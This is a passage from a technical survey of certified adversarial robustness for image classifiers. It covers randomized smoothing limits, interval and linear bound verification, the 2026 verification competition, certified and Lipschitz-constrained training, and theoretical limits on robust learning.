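Most of the defences in earlier sections were tested with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, while Gaussian smoothing certifies an $\ell_2$ radius. On CIFAR-10, perturbations within that budget can reach an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, so a smoothed classifier must certify that radius to cover them all. With $\sigma=0.5$, it would have to label all but about 1 in 4,000 noisy copies of an image correctly. With $\sigma=1$, labelling 96% correctly would be enough, but the noise in each colour value would have a standard deviation equal to the whole range from black to full brightness.

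At a radius of 1.75, the best result in the table is 8.83%. A classifier that labelled every image "cat" would do better, because it would be right on 10% of the test images and no perturbation could change its answer. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison has 75.28% accuracy under attack at 8/255. That figure is an upper estimate and the 8.83% is a lower bound, so the true robustness of the two classifiers may differ by less. Even so, Gaussian smoothing can currently prove little about robustness at 8/255, the budget that most researchers use.

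The mismatch grows with the number of pixels. If $D$ is the number of values in the image, an $\ell_2$ radius of $R$ covers an $\ell_\infty$ budget of only $R/\sqrt D$. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt D$ is 388, so Cohen and colleagues' largest ImageNet radius, 3.0, covers about 2/255. To cover 8/255 with $p_A=0.99$, $\sigma$ would have to be about 5.2, more than five times the full range of a colour value.

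In 2020, three groups led by Avrim Blum, Aounon Kumar and Greg Yang asked whether another kind of noise could avoid the problem, and found similar limits for broad families of noise. If a certificate uses only the class probabilities, the $\ell_\infty$ radius it can guarantee shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt D$ unless the noise grows to compensate.

Cohen and colleagues point out, however, that larger images can tolerate more noise. Suppose a photograph is enlarged from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels by replacing each pixel with a block of 16 identical ones. Averaging each block reduces the noise by a factor of four, so the classifier can tolerate a $\sigma$ four times as large. The $\ell_2$ length of a given $\ell_\infty$ budget also grows by a factor of four, so the two effects cancel. Real photographs are less repetitive, but neighbouring pixels are often similar. The growth with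 $D$ is therefore less of a problem for high-resolution photographs than the formula suggests, although the mismatch is already severe on CIFAR-10.

The barriers also do not rule out certificates that use more information about the base classifier. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a radius that accounts for how quickly the classifier's output can change near the image. It concludes that this local information is crucial for closing the gap between the robustness smoothing can prove and the robustness measured under attack.

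### Discarding some of the noisy copies

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that a certificate can be false if the defender tries to improve the vote by ignoring noisy copies that the classifier is unsure about, or that fall outside some set of acceptable images. Suppose a system discards nine out of ten copies and gives 90% of the rest the label $A$. Putting $p_A=0.9$ into the formula would be a mistake, because the theorem uses the share of all copies that were both kept and labelled $A$, which is only 9%. An attack can also change how many copies the system keeps.

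They give an example with a single input number and $\sigma=1$. The system keeps only noisy copies below −1, which get label 0, and above 1, which get label 1. The label therefore changes at exactly 0. For an input of −0.1, the probabilities of keeping a copy with label 0 and with label 1 are

$$\Phi(-0.9)=0.184,\qquad \Phi(-1.1)=0.136.$$

Label 0 gets 57.6% of the counted votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the boundary is only 0.1 away, so an input of 0.01 gets the other label even though it lies within the supposed radius.

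The defender can correct the certificate by counting discarded copies in the total. With $p_A=0.184$ and $p_B=0.136$, the radius is $\frac12(-0.9+1.1)=0.1$, the exact distance to the boundary. This correction changes neither the classifier's labels nor the number of times the network runs. The uncorrected formula is also safe if the acceptable set is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The set in the example has a gap in the middle, so it is not convex.

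The mistake matters in practice. Khilji and colleagues examined a published confidence filter and found images whose labels changed within radii calculated only from the votes that remained after filtering.

### Reducing the computation

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image, using one graphics card. Small devices are much slower. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a credit-card-sized computer, Lin and colleagues needed 691 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies, even with a compact network.

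*RRISE* (2026) reviews several ways to reduce this work, such as using fewer copies for easy images, reusing results from related classifiers, and stopping once the estimated radius is stable. In Lin and colleagues' comparison with $\sigma=0.5$, one early-stopping method took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 was 51.2%, compared with 51.8% for ordinary sampling.

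Lin and colleagues' own method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, takes 0.7 seconds. It runs the network once on the image without noise, treats the network as linear near that image, and estimates how noise would spread the class scores. It then samples from an approximation of the resulting distribution, which takes hardly any computation. They report 81.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, using a network never trained on noise.

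The 81.1% is not certified in the same sense as the other figures, because Lin and colleagues' method samples from the approximation and its confidence bound does not cover the approximation's error. They prove that this error is small when the class scores vary little, but noise with a typical length of 27.7 can take an image far outside the region where a network is nearly linear. Without a bound on the error at that noise level, the radius is an estimate. When they applied ordinary smoothing to a network trained without noise, certified accuracy at the same radius was 0.8%, because such a network mislabels most noisy images.

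In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) also give up part of the guarantee, but they state how much. They replace the certificate with a quick test on one noisy copy of the image, which approves the label if its score is above a threshold. They choose the threshold using a few hundred unlabelled images, each run once through the full certificate. On average, the test should then falsely approve at most 5% of future images, where a false approval means approving a label that an attack has changed.

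The smoothing theorem tells them how strict to be. With $\sigma=0.5$, an attack of $\ell_2$ length $r$ can raise a false-approval rate of

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-r/\sigma\big)$$

to at most 5%. For $r=0.14$, they therefore aim for a rate of about 2.7% on the unattacked images. For $r=0.75$, the target would be 0.08%. Their formula for the threshold counts one extra false approval as a precaution, which with 500 images already amounts to 0.2%, so the test can't approve anything at that radius.

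On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the test correctly certified 48.5% of images at a radius of 0.14, compared with 56.1% for ordinary smoothing. It needed 51 runs of the network per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of the 51 were used to choose the label. At a radius of 0.5, it correctly certified 28.0%, compared with 47.6%. Using the full certificate whenever the test rejects an image recovers the lost coverage at the smallest radius, but takes 829 runs on average.

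The 5% limit applies to the average over images like those used to set the threshold, not to each image. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the test for work that can tolerate some errors, such as monitoring or checking large datasets. It is less suitable when attackers can choose which images to submit, because they could look for the kinds of image that the test most often approves by mistake.

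## What can be proved without random noise?

Randomized smoothing certifies the classifier's most common prediction across noisy copies of an image, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Other methods certify the network itself by calculation, without sampling. They model adversarial noise only as the set $S$ of permitted changes.

Let $z_j(x)$ be the score for class $j$. The margin over class $j$ is the amount by which the correct class $y$ beats it. The label survives every permitted change if

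$$\min_{\delta\in S}\ \min_{j\neq y}\ \big[z_y(x+\delta)-z_j(x+\delta)\big]>0.$$

An attack such as PGD may miss the true minimum, so a proof needs a lower bound on that minimum. If the bound is positive, the label is safe. If it is negative, the label may still be safe, because the bound may be too loose.

### Interval bounds

Consider a small network with two inputs, two classes and the margin

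$$m(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-0.3.$$

ReLU, the most common operation between layers, replaces negative numbers with zero. At $x=(0.5,\,0.3)$ the margin is $0.8-0.2-0.3=0.3$. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the range of every value in the network, one layer at a time.

1. $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.4.
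2. The sum $x_1+x_2$ lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and the difference $x_1-x_2$ between 0 and 0.4.
3. ReLU changes neither range, since neither value can be negative.
4. The margin is at least $0.6-0.4-0.3=-0.1$.

IBP therefore fails to certify this input, although no allowed perturbation changes its label. Both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, so the margin is $(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)-0.3=2x_2-0.3$, which is never below 0.1. IBP's bound is too loose because it combines the smallest sum, which requires $x_1=0.4$, with the largest difference, which requires $x_1=0.6$, and $x_1$ cannot be both at once. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) states that this kind of error grows with the depth of the network.

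### Linear bounds

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and co-workers introduced in 2018, keeps the link between the two terms. It works backwards from the margin, rewriting each value as a linear formula in the values before it until only the inputs remain. It inserts the worst inputs last. In the example, $x_1$ cancels out, the formula becomes $2x_2-0.3$, and the bound is exactly 0.1.

The method loses precision when a ReLU's input $v$ can be either negative or positive. If $v$ lies between $l<0$ and $h>0$, no single linear formula describes the ReLU, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines:

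$$\alpha v\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(v)\ \le\ \frac{h\,(v-l)}{h-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

If the attacker's budget in the example rises to 0.14, the difference $x_1-x_2$ can be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.48. Using the upper line for its ReLU, CROWN arrives at

$$m\ \ge\ \tfrac17x_1+\tfrac{13}{7}x_2-0.369,$$

which can be as low as −0.02. The true minimum is 0.02, so CROWN now fails as well. For this network, intervals can certify budgets below 0.075 and CROWN budgets below 0.133, while the label is actually safe up to 0.15.

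A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slope $\alpha$ of each lower line by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. It would not help here, because the bound depends only on the upper line.

### Branch and bound

We can close the remaining gap by treating two cases separately. If $x_1-x_2\ge0$, the margin is $2x_2-0.3$, which is at least 0.02. If $x_1-x_2\le0$, the second ReLU is zero and the margin is $x_1+x_2-0.3$, which is at least 0.22. Both bounds are positive, so the label is safe at a budget of 0.14.

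Branch and bound repeats this on a large scale. It picks an uncertain ReLU, splits the problem into two cases, bounds each one, discards those it has proved and splits the others again. The leading program, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear bounds. Its developers explain in a 2026 report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, that the β part builds the conditions for each case into the calculation of the bounds, which runs efficiently on graphics processors.

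Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that no allowed perturbation changes the label or finds one that does. An incomplete verifier, such as CROWN alone, may return "unknown". Complete verification can be slow because 50 uncertain ReLUs can produce up to $2^{50}$ cases, about $10^{15}$, and image classifiers can have thousands of such ReLUs.

No fast method is likely to verify every network exactly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably stable networks, recounts Guy Katz and co-workers' 2017 proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is this hard because a ReLU network can represent 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which variables must be set to true (1) or false (0) so that every clause in a list holds. For the clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b)$ equals 1 if the variables break the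 clause and 0 otherwise. Subtracting one such unit per clause from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the puzzle does not allow. A second output therefore adds up $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)$ over all the variables. Each term is zero at 0 and 1 but positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A fast exact verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do. This is a worst-case result, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

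### The 2026 competition

The verification competition compares programs on common hardware. The problems range from aircraft collision avoidance to image classification, and a solution can be either a proof or a counterexample. In July 2026, α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

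One entry, SuperSimple, shows how much branch and bound contributes, because it never splits a problem into cases. It runs PGD to look for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. It solved 1,551 problems, but about two thirds of its solutions were counterexamples. On 60 robustness problems for image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each found 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple proved none of the others robust, while α,β-CROWN proved 27 and left 22 unsolved. The organisers deliberately included many hard cases, so the unsolved share is much smaller for ordinary images.

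High scores in the competition do not mean that verifiers can handle every modern network. For example, the competition's two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 each have fewer than 80,000 weights and about 60% clean accuracy, and the perturbation budget is only 1/255.

### Training a network to be provable

Adversarial training produces networks that resist attacks but are very hard to verify. Melis and colleagues trained one for a perturbation budget of 2/255 that was 88.67% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 72.41% accurate under AutoAttack. Given 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier α,β-CROWN verified none of the first ten. Ten images are a small sample, but a network with 72% provable accuracy would be extremely unlikely to fail verification on all of them.

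Certified training instead reduces an upper bound on the loss. If $\underline m_j$ is the interval lower bound on the margin over class $j$, the trainer minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{IBP}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-\underline m_j}\Big).$$

For the small network with a budget of 0.1, the loss is 0.554 without an attack and 0.644 under the worst attack. The interval loss of 0.744 is an upper bound on this worst-case loss, which PGD approaches from below.

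Networks trained with linear bounds consistently do worse than networks trained with intervals, even though linear bounds are tighter. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations. Jovanović and co-workers found that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. Mao and co-workers showed that interval training, unlike training with other bounds, changes the network so that its interval bounds become tight.

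The small network illustrates the second explanation. Within a budget of 0.1, its margin equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2)-0.3$. Intervals give the exact minimum of 0.1 for this formula, because no term has to cancel another. The interval loss therefore favours the simpler formula, even though both networks behave the same way. But the loss also discourages useful calculations that rely on cancellation. Networks trained on intervals alone had a clean accuracy of only 67.49% at 2/255 and 48.51% at 8/255.

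Recent methods therefore mix attacks with intervals. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum,

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{PGD}}+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}},$$

where $\alpha$ is now the weight of the interval loss. SABR finds an adversarial example and computes intervals for a small box around it instead of the whole set. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest. None of these losses is a true upper bound, so a low value proves nothing. That does no harm to the certificates, because a verifier computes them after training.

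Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, replaces the PGD loss with a comparison to an adversarially trained teacher. The student receives the attacked image and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the clean one. With ordinary labels, a larger margin always lowers the loss. But if the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.3, the target is a finite margin of $\log 2\approx0.69$.

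The table compares teachers and students on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT student | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT student | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

At 8/255, the student's certified accuracy is less than one point below its accuracy under attack, so a better verifier could raise it by less than a point. Training has a larger effect, lowering the student's clean accuracy by almost 20 points. Reducing the weight of the interval loss recovers some of that accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, reducing the weight at first raised certified accuracy too, but below a certain weight the network quickly became impossible to certify.

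### Networks with a limited rate of change

Another approach limits how quickly the scores can change, which makes a separate verifier unnecessary. If the scores $F(x)$ have a Lipschitz constant of $L$ in the $\ell_p$ norm, so that they change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, the label stays the same within the radius

$$\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{2^{1/q}\,L},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

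The $\ell_2$ radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt2\,L$. For $\ell_\infty$ the divisor is $2L$, because an attack might lower the top score and raise its rival's by the full amount at once. With $L=1$, a margin of 0.2 gives an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.141. The network needs to run only once, since the margin is part of its normal output.

Every ordinary ReLU network has a Lipschitz constant, but finding a useful upper limit on it is difficult. The simplest method multiplies the constants of the layers. In the small network, each of the two layers can double an $\ell_\infty$ change, so the product is 4. Dividing the margin of 0.3 by 4 gives a radius of 0.075, which is half the true radius and the same as the one from intervals. (The factor of 2 is not needed because the formula already gives the margin.) With 20 layers that could each double a change, the product would exceed a million and the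 radius would be too small to be useful.

In $\ell_2$, the same calculation gives $\sqrt2\times\sqrt2=2$ and a radius of 0.15, which is exact. The first layer stretches every change by the same factor, so the calculation loses no precision. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, also scale all changes equally, with a constant of 1. Designers therefore build networks from orthogonal or nearly orthogonal layers, then train them to produce large margins.

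Keeping the layers orthogonal used to take so much computation that these networks stayed small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) adjust the weights so that each matrix stays orthogonal during training. They also replace convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with one-position shifts of some channels. They chose shifts because they proved that a convolution acting on one channel at a time, with opposite edges of the image joined, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. Instead of ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged.

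This let Hu and colleagues train a network with two billion weights on ImageNet. The network certified 41.2% of images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, with 57.0% clean accuracy. At a radius of 1.0, a version trained for larger changes certified 22.4%, far below the 52.4% that Sun and colleagues measured for randomized smoothing with a diffusion denoiser.

### The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

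The table gives leading results, in percent, from papers published in 2026. SortNet is older, but still has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison.

| Norm and budget | Network | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | CNN-7 with MTL-IBP, reported by Ladner and colleagues | 83.54 | 66.04 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 |
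| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | SortNet, a Lipschitz-limited network | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| $\ell_2$, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| $\ell_2$, 36/255 | LipNeXt with generated training images | 92.7 | 81.7 |

At 2/255, verification is still an obstacle. For the network with 66.04% certified accuracy, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.58% of the images, so the network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.62%. On a wider version of that network, it ran out of time on 14.33%. The limit was 1,000 seconds per image, as in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). At 8/255, it ran out of time on less than 1.5% of the images.

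Lipschitz-limited networks lead by so much at 8/255 that *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) omits this budget when it compares progress among ReLU networks. SortNet is much less competitive at 2/255, where it certifies 56.94%. At 8/255 it certifies 40.39%, which is still far below the 75.28% accuracy that the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison keeps under attack. The 75.28% is only an upper estimate, but SortNet's accuracy is below 75.28% even on clean images.

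The $\ell_2$ results look better partly because the budget is small. A radius of 36/255, or 0.141, is less than a third of the standard $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. At 108/255, or 0.42, the larger LipNeXt network certifies 55.8%. Chen and colleagues' smoothed diffusion classifier certified 70.7% at 0.5, though with far more computation.

### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate covers only the set of changes it was computed for. BRONet, the network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), has a certified accuracy of 70.6% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 21.0%. The certificates were correct, because the $\ell_2$ length of such an attack can be about 12 times the certified radius. A defender can certify other kinds of change by placing a generator in front of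 the classifier and bounding the two together, as one of the competition's benchmarks does. The proof then covers only the images the generator can produce.

Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0, whereas $(10^8-10^8)+1$ gives 1. A network's scores can therefore depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers, and a very small proven margin might disappear when the network runs on different hardware. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, can account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

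Rounding also affected scoring in the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke a constraint by a tiny amount, so one program could prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. In 2026, the organisers required the input to meet its limits exactly and ran every counterexample through the same version of the same software. If the output missed its condition by no more than $10^{-4}$, the program kept its points, but the counterexample no longer counted against another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases extremely close to the boundary can still be decided either way.

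The verifier may also contain bugs. The competition's organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for fourth-placed NeuralSAT, one for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck. Some benchmarks test directly for false proofs, using logic puzzles with known answers or networks with counterexamples that PGD rarely finds. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) favour a stronger safeguard, in which the verifier writes out its proof and a separate, reliable program checks it. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

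Finally, as Brau and colleagues emphasise, a certificate guarantees only that a label is stable, so the label may still be wrong. Certified accuracy excludes wrong labels because researchers know the true labels of their test images, but a deployed system does not have them. SortNet mislabels about 45% of clean CIFAR-10 images at its 8/255 setting, and it can issue a valid certificate for a wrong label.

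## Does theory limit how robust any classifier can be?

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison still mislabels about one attacked image in four. Researchers have proved several limits on robustness that could explain an error rate like this. Each limit depends on assumptions about the data, the learner or the attacker, and applies to photographs only if those assumptions hold.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

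Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1).$$

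The average of the weak features predicts the label well, but an attacker can reverse it, as with the faint brightness difference in the earlier made-up example. If $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, the sign of the average is right more than 99% of the time. With 3,072 weak features, $\eta$ is 0.054, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$, or 0.108, is enough to make them look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature is safe because reversing its sign takes a change of more than 1.

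Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p=0.95$ and $\delta=0.01$, the limit is 19%. On clean data, the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones in 5% of inputs, and in those cases the weak ones are right. A classifier that is 99% accurate can be wrong on only 1% of inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of these cases. After the attack, the features disagree in 95% of inputs, and the strong one is right. These inputs are indistinguishable from clean inputs where the features disagree, so the classifier still follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19% of all inputs.

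More data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. But the trade is worthwhile for the defender, because a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Giving up about four points of clean accuracy therefore raises the limit on robust accuracy from 19% to 95%.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

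Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that photographs are not like this. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each training image to the nearest image of another class. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual budget. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it was 0.094 after they removed three of the 73,257 images that were duplicates or very noisy.

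Suppose any two possible images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. A classifier that picks the nearest class is then perfectly accurate, and robust to any change smaller than $r$, because the changed image is less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others. If the CIFAR-10 measurement held for all possible images, $r$ would be 0.106, or 27/255.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only a sample of the distribution, but still conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Their measurement only weakly supports this, because Tsipras and colleagues' task would pass the same test. In 50,000 inputs drawn from that task, with 3,072 weak features, the closest pair from different classes would typically be about 3.8 apart, which is 35 times the budget that defeats every highly accurate classifier. The distance is this large because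 random points with thousands of coordinates nearly always differ a lot in at least one of them.

Human vision is better evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and fairly robust, because people label clean photographs accurately and mostly ignore pixel changes of 8/255.

### Natural error, boundary error and TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error rate into two parts:

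$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Mądry and colleagues' network has 87.3% accuracy on clean inputs and 45.8% under PGD, so its natural error is 12.7% and its boundary error is at least 41.5%.

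The two parts can conflict completely. Suppose the line from 0 to 1 is divided into strips of width $\varepsilon$ that alternate between negative and positive. The most accurate classifier follows the strips and has no natural error, but every point is within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error. The classes touch in this example, which Yang and colleagues think rarely happens with photographs.

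The split led to a training method called TRADES, which gives each part its own term in the loss:

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term rewards the right label on the clean image. The second penalises the network if noise changes its predicted probabilities, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Zhang, Yu and co-workers proved, for two classes, that a loss of this kind gives an upper bound on the robust error, and that no tighter bound holds for all distributions. They reported about 57% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with about 47% for the best earlier defence.

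In principle, raising $\beta$ increases robustness and lowers clean accuracy, but real networks do not follow this trade-off neatly. When Yang and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 1 to 6, accuracy under PGD rose from 43.7% to 48.6% and clean accuracy fell by only half a point. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) found that raising $\beta$ from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 93.1% and also lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, from 71.3% to 70.7%.

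### How many examples robustness needs

A robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset size there is a family of tasks with this problem. Each task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and an accurate classifier is easy to learn. But every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family. One feature reveals the label, but an attacker can erase that feature. The other features are robust, but the dataset is too small to learn how they determine the label.

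Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already calculated how much more data robustness needs in a simpler task. The input is $x\sim\mathcal N(y\theta,\sigma^2I)$, where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt d$ and $\sigma$ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$. One training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, using a linear classifier with weights $w=yx$. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$ that is not too small and at most 1/4, the average of $n$ such vectors has 99% robust accuracy if

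$$n\ge c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d,$$

where $c$ is a constant. If $n$ is smaller than this by a factor of about $\log d$, no algorithm does noticeably better than 50%.

With $d=3072$, $\sigma=4.8$ and one training example, each weight consists of a signal of typical size 1 and noise of size 4.8. On a clean input, the noise in the different weights mostly cancels, and the error rate is about 1%. An attacker with $\varepsilon=0.25$ can make the noise add up instead, which raises the error rate to about 48%. Averaging five examples reduces the noise in each weight to 2.1, and the error rate under attack falls below 1%. At this size, robustness therefore requires five times as many examples as clean accuracy. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt d$ is seven times larger, and the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion.

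The result depends on the Gaussian noise. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all +1 or −1. For these inputs, rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes the attack, so one example is enough again. This fits the earlier finding that turning pixels black or white protects handwritten digits.

On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks correctly classified nearly all of their attacked training images but only about 47% of attacked test images. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the dataset might be too small to train a standard network robustly.

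Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the extra examples do not need labels. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to label the others, and then trained robustly on all of them. In the Gaussian task, this method needs only as many true labels as clean accuracy does, though the number of unlabelled examples still grows with $\sqrt d$. Adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under PGD from 55.4% with TRADES alone to 62.5%, and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. On SVHN, replacing the guessed labels of 531,000 extra images with the true ones raised robust accuracy by at most one percentage point. It makes sense that the images matter more than their labels, since the second term of the TRADES loss contains no label.

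Generated images can also improve robustness. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on CIFAR-10 alone and got 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under PGD. When generated images made up 90% of the training mix, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. The diffusion model that produced the images was itself trained on CIFAR-10's training set, so the images added no outside information about the classes. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every algorithm, including one that first trains an image generator. CIFAR-10 was therefore large enough for robust accuracy well above 47%, and the training methods of 2018 did not make full use of it.

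### Classifiers that only a vote can make robust

Learning theorists usually look for guarantees that hold for every distribution. The learner chooses from a fixed class of candidate classifiers, such as all networks of one design. The VC dimension $v$ measures the size of this class as the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with 3,072 inputs and no constant term, $v$ is 3,072. In ordinary learning, picking the candidate with the fewest training errors works whenever $v$ is finite, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to $v$.

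Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that the same recipe can fail against an attacker, however many examples the learner has. Imagine 30 images, all positive, and too far apart for their perturbation sets to overlap. Each candidate mislabels one point near each of ten images and labels everything else positive. No two candidates mislabel the same point, so the VC dimension is only 1. If only 20 of the images occur in practice, one candidate has all its mislabelled points near the other ten and is perfectly robust.

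A learner that has seen ten of the 20 can choose a candidate with no flaws near those ten, but must guess about the rest. On average, five of the candidate's ten flaws lie near images that do occur, so its robust error is 25%. The same problem arises for larger samples with larger collections.

A majority vote among any three candidates solves the problem: no two candidates share a flawed point, so the vote is positive everywhere. The voted classifier is not one of the candidates, which is what "improperly" means in the title. Montasser and colleagues proved that a learner that may choose a classifier outside the class can always learn robustly if $v$ is finite, but their method sometimes needed a number of examples exponential in $v$.

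In 2026, two papers removed the exponential. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, trains robust classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by voting. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, include each training image in a given run with probability one half. They proved that, in the worst case over distributions, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

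Their proof, for the case where some candidate is perfectly robust, leaves out one image and takes a vote among the classifiers trained on the others. If the vote is wrong on some attacked version of that image, at least half of those classifiers are wrong there. A classifier trained with the image is right on every attacked version of it, so each error shows that the image was missing from that run. A class with a small VC dimension can produce only a limited number of error patterns, too few to identify many missing images. So at most $60v$ images can cause an error when left out in turn, however many training images there are.

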